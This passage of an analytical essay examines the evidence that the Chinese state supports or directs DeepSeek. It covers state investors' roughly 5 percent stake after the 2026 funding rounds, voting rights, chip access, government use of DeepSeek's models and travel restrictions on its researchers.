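The House committee also cited DeepSeek's location and connections. Its offices are in Hangzhou's Chengxi innovation corridor, whose official plan invokes Xi Jinping Thought. Brazil (2025) calls the corridor heavily state-subsidised in *DeepSeek’s Background Raises Multiple Concerns*. Liang studied under Xiang Zhiyu, whose research has military uses such as drone swarms. The committee reported ties to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that China's science ministry describes as central to building national scientific strength.

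None of this is strong evidence that DeepSeek serves the Party. A professor's research is a poor guide to what a former student does years later, and local plans in China routinely cite the leader's doctrine. The committee's passage on Zhejiang Lab cites the Jamestown Foundation's February 2025 article, which does not mention the laboratory.

Scanlon made a better argument from the same surroundings in Lawfare, an American national security publication. She described the support that China offers AI companies in general, including investment funds, research grants and city contracts. Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, received the second-largest share of a $3 billion national research programme. So the state probably helped train some of the people DeepSeek hired, though it did the same for DeepSeek's competitors. Direct help looks small beside what High-Flyer spent. Zhejiang was among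 at least 17 provinces that promised vouchers for computing time, worth up to about $300,000 per company. According to the Jamestown Foundation, High-Flyer may have put $410 million into DeepSeek at the start, more than a thousand times the largest voucher.

Scanlon also thinks the state pushed High-Flyer into AI by cracking down on speculative investment in 2021. The crackdown may have given Liang another reason to move into AI, but High-Flyer had already invested more than 1 billion yuan in its two computing clusters by that year. Discouraging a fund from trading is also weak evidence that the state was selecting it as a champion.

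### Recognition before R1

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, made the most careful version of the argument. It argued that an observer could have foreseen DeepSeek's success from three kinds of signs: official recognition, closeness to leading research institutions, and a network of affiliated companies with technical experience.

Five companies in that network, including Beijing DeepSeek and High-Flyer's technology arm, hold the intellectual property behind DeepSeek. In November 2023 High-Flyer's AI business took a 2,000-square-metre research site in Beijing's Zhongguancun district, at an address shared with Google, Intel and an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Internet users had speculated that the academy was secretly behind DeepSeek, partly because one of its institutes was a few doors away. Jamestown found no evidence for this and suggested instead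 that private companies may have become more capable than state institutions.

As part of its official recognition, Beijing DeepSeek became one of thirty main drafting units for a national data security standard. Jamestown dates the plan for that standard to March 2023 and the company's founding to May, so the company must have joined later, unless one of the dates is wrong. Work on a standard gives a company contact with regulators and some influence over technical rules, but it does not put the company under their orders.

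Jamestown called the role of official approval in DeepSeek's rise debatable. Such approval in China usually signals financial and practical help, but officials also give it to firms that are already doing well. Jamestown's findings do contradict any version of the outsider story in which officials had never heard of Liang's companies before January 2025. A weakness of its method is that Jamestown chose its signs after it knew which company had succeeded, and did not count the companies that had the same signs but did not succeed.

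### How common is high-tech enterprise status?

Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) reported that authorities in Zhejiang granted DeepSeek national high-tech enterprise status in December 2023. This official designation gives qualifying companies lower taxes and access to subsidies. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, took the award to suggest that DeepSeek's rise had government support "at the highest level". Scanlon, who cites the broadcaster's investigation, called the status coveted and presented it as part of China's effort to foster its own AI companies.

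The sources disagree about which company received the status. Radio Free Asia says it was a Ningbo investment partnership belonging to High-Flyer, while Scanlon says it was DeepSeek itself. Jamestown says it was Hangzhou High-Flyer Technology, which received the status in 2020 and again in 2023. Jamestown's version is probably the most reliable, because it cites the science ministry's records. If it is right, the 2023 award looks routine, since the company had already qualified three years earlier. An award to DeepSeek in December 2023, when it was only months old, might have looked like early favour.

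The number of companies that receive the certification matters more than its name. According to Jamestown's notes, 8,463 companies in Zhejiang received it in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023. Zhejiang is one of China's 31 provincial-level regions, so the national total must be far higher. Even if China's top leaders were personally backing 100 companies in Zhejiang in 2023, and all 100 received the certification that year, a company picked at random from the 2023 list would have had only about a 0.8 percent chance of being one of them.

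High-Flyer would very likely have held the status without high-level backing in Beijing, since it was a technology-heavy company with large computing clusters and thousands of other local firms qualified. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether it had such backing. High-Flyer Technology also received the city of Hangzhou's award for innovative small and medium-sized firms, as did 1,273 other companies. If High-Flyer claimed the benefits, these awards make "state-subsidized" defensible in a weak sense, but much of Zhejiang's technology industry is state-subsidized in that sense.

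### The claim that the state directs DeepSeek

There is strong evidence that DeepSeek must obey the state and fairly good evidence that the military wants its models, but much thinner evidence that the state directs the company. OpenAI asserted state control in a single sentence, and the only outside source linked on that page was a Cisco security test. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) dismissed the warning as a tired argument that Americans had already used against Huawei and TikTok, and noted that OpenAI was asking the government to ban a competitor. OpenAI's interest in a ban is a reason for caution, but the lack of evidence is a more serious problem. The House committee's own report from the following month says that Liang kept effective control of DeepSeek through his shareholdings.

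In their November 2026 report, the committees argue more broadly that Beijing deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about binding foreign users to it. The committees say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers survive heavy losses. This is a stronger case than anyone could make in early 2025, when DeepSeek had no state investor. But Liang was publishing open weights before he met the premier, and the state may have adopted a practice that companies had begun for their own reasons.

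The committees also report that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and in October 2026 it proposed export restrictions on some of them, according to ABC News. The committees present such limits as the next stage of the same strategy, in which Chinese companies make foreigners dependent and then raise prices. If free release and restriction both count as proof of this strategy, it is hard to say what would count against it. Officials may instead have grown worried about giving away valuable technology. An export rule that stopped DeepSeek from publishing a model it wanted to release would be much stronger evidence of state control over its decisions than a tax certificate.

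## State money, votes, chips and travel limits since 2025

In early 2025 DeepSeek showed none of Code Smith's four signs of deeper state involvement, at least in public. By November 2026 it clearly showed one, direct state funding. There is much less evidence of the other three, which are golden shares or board seats, preferential access to computing power or data, and major government contracts. Officials had also begun to decide which AI researchers could travel abroad, which gives the state influence without owning shares.

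### Two funding rounds

Liang was at first wary of government-linked investors because he thought a connection to Beijing would make it harder to win users abroad, according to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*. The state-owned Bank of China had offered him a low-interest loan, but it is unclear whether he took it.

A year later, Liang decided to raise money for a reason that had little to do with the state. Competitors were offering his researchers huge pay packages, and he wanted outside investors to put a price on DeepSeek's share options so that staff would stay. He planned to raise only a nominal sum, according to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*. The newspaper reported in early May 2026 that the Big Fund was seeking to lead the round. DeepSeek would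 have been the first Chinese developer of language models that the fund had publicly backed.

Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) named the 60 billion yuan national AI fund as a possible lead investor instead of the Big Fund. The two are easy to confuse because the Big Fund is the AI fund's main backer. By 19 May, Fortune (2026) was treating the state's investment as complete, with the Big Fund as lead investor.

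Neither fund ended up leading the round. Liang was the largest backer, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang's June report, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The national AI fund put in about 1 billion. The Big Fund may well have held talks about leading the round, but if the state wanted a large stake in June, it did not get one.

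State investors were far more prominent in the second round. The Information obtained the details for *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and the Chinese technology site 智东西 relayed them in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| From state investors | About 1 billion yuan (2 percent) | About 28.5 billion yuan (27 percent) |
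| Largest contributors | Liang, 20 billion; Tencent, 10 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion each |
| State investors | National AI fund | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life, Citic Securities and others |

Liang may have become less wary of the state because keeping his distance from it had not helped him much abroad. OpenAI had called his company state-controlled when it had no state investor, and several governments had restricted its app. He also had fewer alternatives, since Washington had barred American investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and in 2026 Beijing moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms.

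That left domestic money, much of which belongs to the state. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the data firm Zerone showing that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025. Commitments across a whole market are not strictly comparable with one company's funding round. Still, a Chinese company raising 100 billion yuan would probably take a lot of state money even if officials had no special plans for it, and 27 percent does not look high.

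DeepSeek was also able to choose its investors. People close to the deal told STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, that the company vetted prospective investors and gave them little information. It turned down at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told they could not negotiate. This suggests that the state did not force its money on DeepSeek, though officials could have made their wishes known privately.

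### The size of the state's stake

The state investors bought about 4.6 percent of the company for 28.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The national AI fund's June investment brings the total state stake to just under 5 percent. This estimate assumes that state investors paid the same price per share as everyone else.

Company registry figures also put the state-linked stake in DeepSeek at just under 5 percent. Most second-round investors put their money into a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. China Mobile and Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 percent of the partnership's capital, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Together with China Telecom, an investor linked to China Life, two vehicles of the investment bank CICC and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC, they hold about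 26.5 percent of the partnership, or 4.6 percent of DeepSeek. The national AI fund holds another 0.39 percent directly, according to registry figures in Chuanguan News, a Chinese outlet.

The register also supports the assumption that the national AI fund paid about the same price as Tencent. In the second round, the fund supplied about 0.95 percent of the money and received about 0.93 percent of the new shares, so "subsidy" seems a poor word for its investment. The state could still have helped DeepSeek by raising the price for everyone, since private investors may pay more for a company they think Beijing will protect.

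In August WireScreen put the state's stake in DeepSeek at only 0.28 percent, against the 18.1 percent it traced at Moonshot AI's Beijing company. The DeepSeek figure is now badly out of date, but Moonshot's state stake still looks more than three times as large as DeepSeek's current 5 percent. The comparison is rough because WireScreen's figure for Moonshot leaves out state enterprises, which hold most of the state's stake in DeepSeek. The private funds that bought into DeepSeek may also have government investors, so a full trace could raise the 5 percent figure, perhaps by a lot.

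State investors supplied 19 percent of the money DeepSeek raised in 2026, but they own only about 5 percent of its shares because Liang and his colleagues kept most of the company. The 19 percent figure is easy to mistake for a state stake as large as Moonshot's. Tencent alone invested 20 billion yuan over the two rounds, about two-thirds as much as all the state investors together.

### Who votes

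Ownership would matter less if the state's shares carried unusual powers. In the June round, most outside investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless the company listed earlier. The exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly and, according to WireScreen, holds the only outside stake with voting rights. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a report on Hangzhou's city news site, gives the same account of June and adds that investors in the second-round partnership, including China Mobile and China Telecom, have no votes either. The national AI fund bought its second-round shares directly as well, so it can presumably vote them, although nobody has reported the terms.

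The technology site IT Home reports that Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages the second-round partnership, and puts his combined stake in DeepSeek at about 67.4 percent. The same company manages the first-round partnership, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). If Liang also controls the older partnership that holds his and his colleagues' shares, he controls more than 99 percent of the votes, which leaves the national AI fund too few to block any decision.

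A golden share could change this. The fund's stake is smaller than the 1 percent typical of golden shares, but that does not rule out a veto. A veto would appear in the company's articles or a shareholder agreement, not in a list of shareholders. None of these accounts of the two rounds mentions a veto or a state-appointed director.

The closest thing to evidence is 虎嗅网's commentary *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), which reports that the other outside investors got no board seats and leaves open whether the fund has one. It also links the fund's vote to decisions about computing power. That would be important if true, but the same passage says Liang holds 100 percent of the votes, and the commentary warns that nobody had officially confirmed the terms.

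The national AI fund may have kept its votes because the state wanted a say in DeepSeek's decisions, or at least a way to monitor them. The fund's own investment rules may also explain it. STAR Market Daily reported that one state investor stayed out of the second round because its requirements did not allow it to invest through the partnership. If the AI fund has a similar rule, it had to own its shares directly, and the votes may have come with them. Either way, DeepSeek made an exception for a state fund that it did not make for Tencent, which invested ten times as much in the same round.

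DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which may soon provide better evidence of its ties to the state. The prospectus should disclose any special shareholder rights, as well as the company's directors, subsidies and largest customers. Zhipu's prospectus has already provided such evidence about that company, putting government bodies' stake at 4.9 percent and Tsinghua University's at a further 3.5 percent.

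### Chips and computing power

State influence on DeepSeek's technical choices is clearest in its chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors after R1 came out, and that the company then failed to complete a training run on them. Officials therefore seem to have encouraged the switch that ChinaTalk blames for V4's delay. Encouragement is weaker than an order, but a Chinese company would find it hard to ignore.

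In the end, DeepSeek compromised by training V4 on Nvidia hardware but optimising it to answer users' requests on Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Officials got a prominent customer for Chinese chips, though not a model trained on them. This was still valuable to them because developers abroad who adopt DeepSeek's models might have a reason to consider Huawei's hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

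The state also helps decide which foreign chips DeepSeek can lawfully import. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved the company's purchase of Nvidia's H200 chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also received approvals, so the decision did not favour DeepSeek over these rivals. The approvals may not have led to many deliveries, since in May the Financial Times still described Nvidia's advanced products as banned from China.

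DeepSeek's second funding round is some evidence against it having privileged access to computing power. It doubled the size of the round partly because Nvidia hardware was getting more expensive, which would have been less of a worry if it already had all the computing power it needed. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries, according to The Information. American export controls cover these chips, so the servers presumably reach China through unofficial channels. The price rise does not prove that DeepSeek bought any, and the state could be giving it Huawei chips on good terms while DeepSeek looks for Nvidia chips elsewhere.

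The investors in the second round could change this. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres, and SMIC makes chips. DeepSeek reportedly wanted investors that could also be business partners. A supply deal with either telecom operator on terms unavailable to Moonshot or Zhipu would count as preferential access, and so would special access to the operators' data. No such deal or access has come to light.

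### Government users and contracts

Chinese officials quickly adopted DeepSeek's models. In February 2025, for example, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on them to help with official paperwork. Such announcements show that officials favoured DeepSeek, but they are weak evidence of its income, because a district can use the open weights without paying the company.

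To win a major government contract, DeepSeek would have to sell a product or service, and for most of this period it hardly tried to. The Financial Times wrote in May 2026 that the company had concentrated on training new models instead of building a business selling AI to companies. The comparison with Lenovo, which could count on sales to the state, is therefore weak. DeepSeek would lose nothing if Futian's civil servants, who may depend on its models, switched to Alibaba's.

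That could change as investors look for a return. STAR Market Daily reports that some of the internet companies that joined the second round plan to do business with DeepSeek. State-owned investors might do the same. If they do, it will matter whether DeepSeek competes for the work, because winning an open tender with a better model is not the kind of support that makes a national champion.

### Passports and permission to travel

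Travel limits on DeepSeek's staff tightened in stages. In March 2025, some employees began handing their passports to the company, on the grounds that their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes this as the first publicly reported case at a private Chinese AI company. Companies sometimes presented the arrangement as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. Around the same time, the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but did not ban such trips.

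The government's role was clearer by May 2026. Some AI engineers at private firms already had to report foreign travel. Now government agencies required certain people at companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba to get approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but extending the practice to private companies was unusual.

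In 2025, officials in Zhejiang also screened DeepSeek's prospective investors, but according to accounts of the second round in 2026, the company did the vetting. Officials may have stepped back once the company had its own procedure, or they may have continued without it being reported.

The simplest explanation for these restrictions is that the state was protecting an asset. They make it harder for foreign companies to hire DeepSeek's researchers or learn its methods, which is also in Liang's interest. But they also give the state some control, because a researcher who needs permission to attend a conference abroad has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, as does a founder who may want to meet foreign customers. The restrictions are stronger evidence of state power over DeepSeek than a stake of about 5 percent, most of which carries no votes. They do not show that officials choose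 what the company researches or releases. Nor do they show that DeepSeek has a special status, because they also apply to Alibaba.

The travel restrictions could harm the company they are meant to protect. Ambitious engineers may leave China earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Liang seems to have thought so too, since he first sought outside money to make his researchers' share options valuable enough that they would stay.
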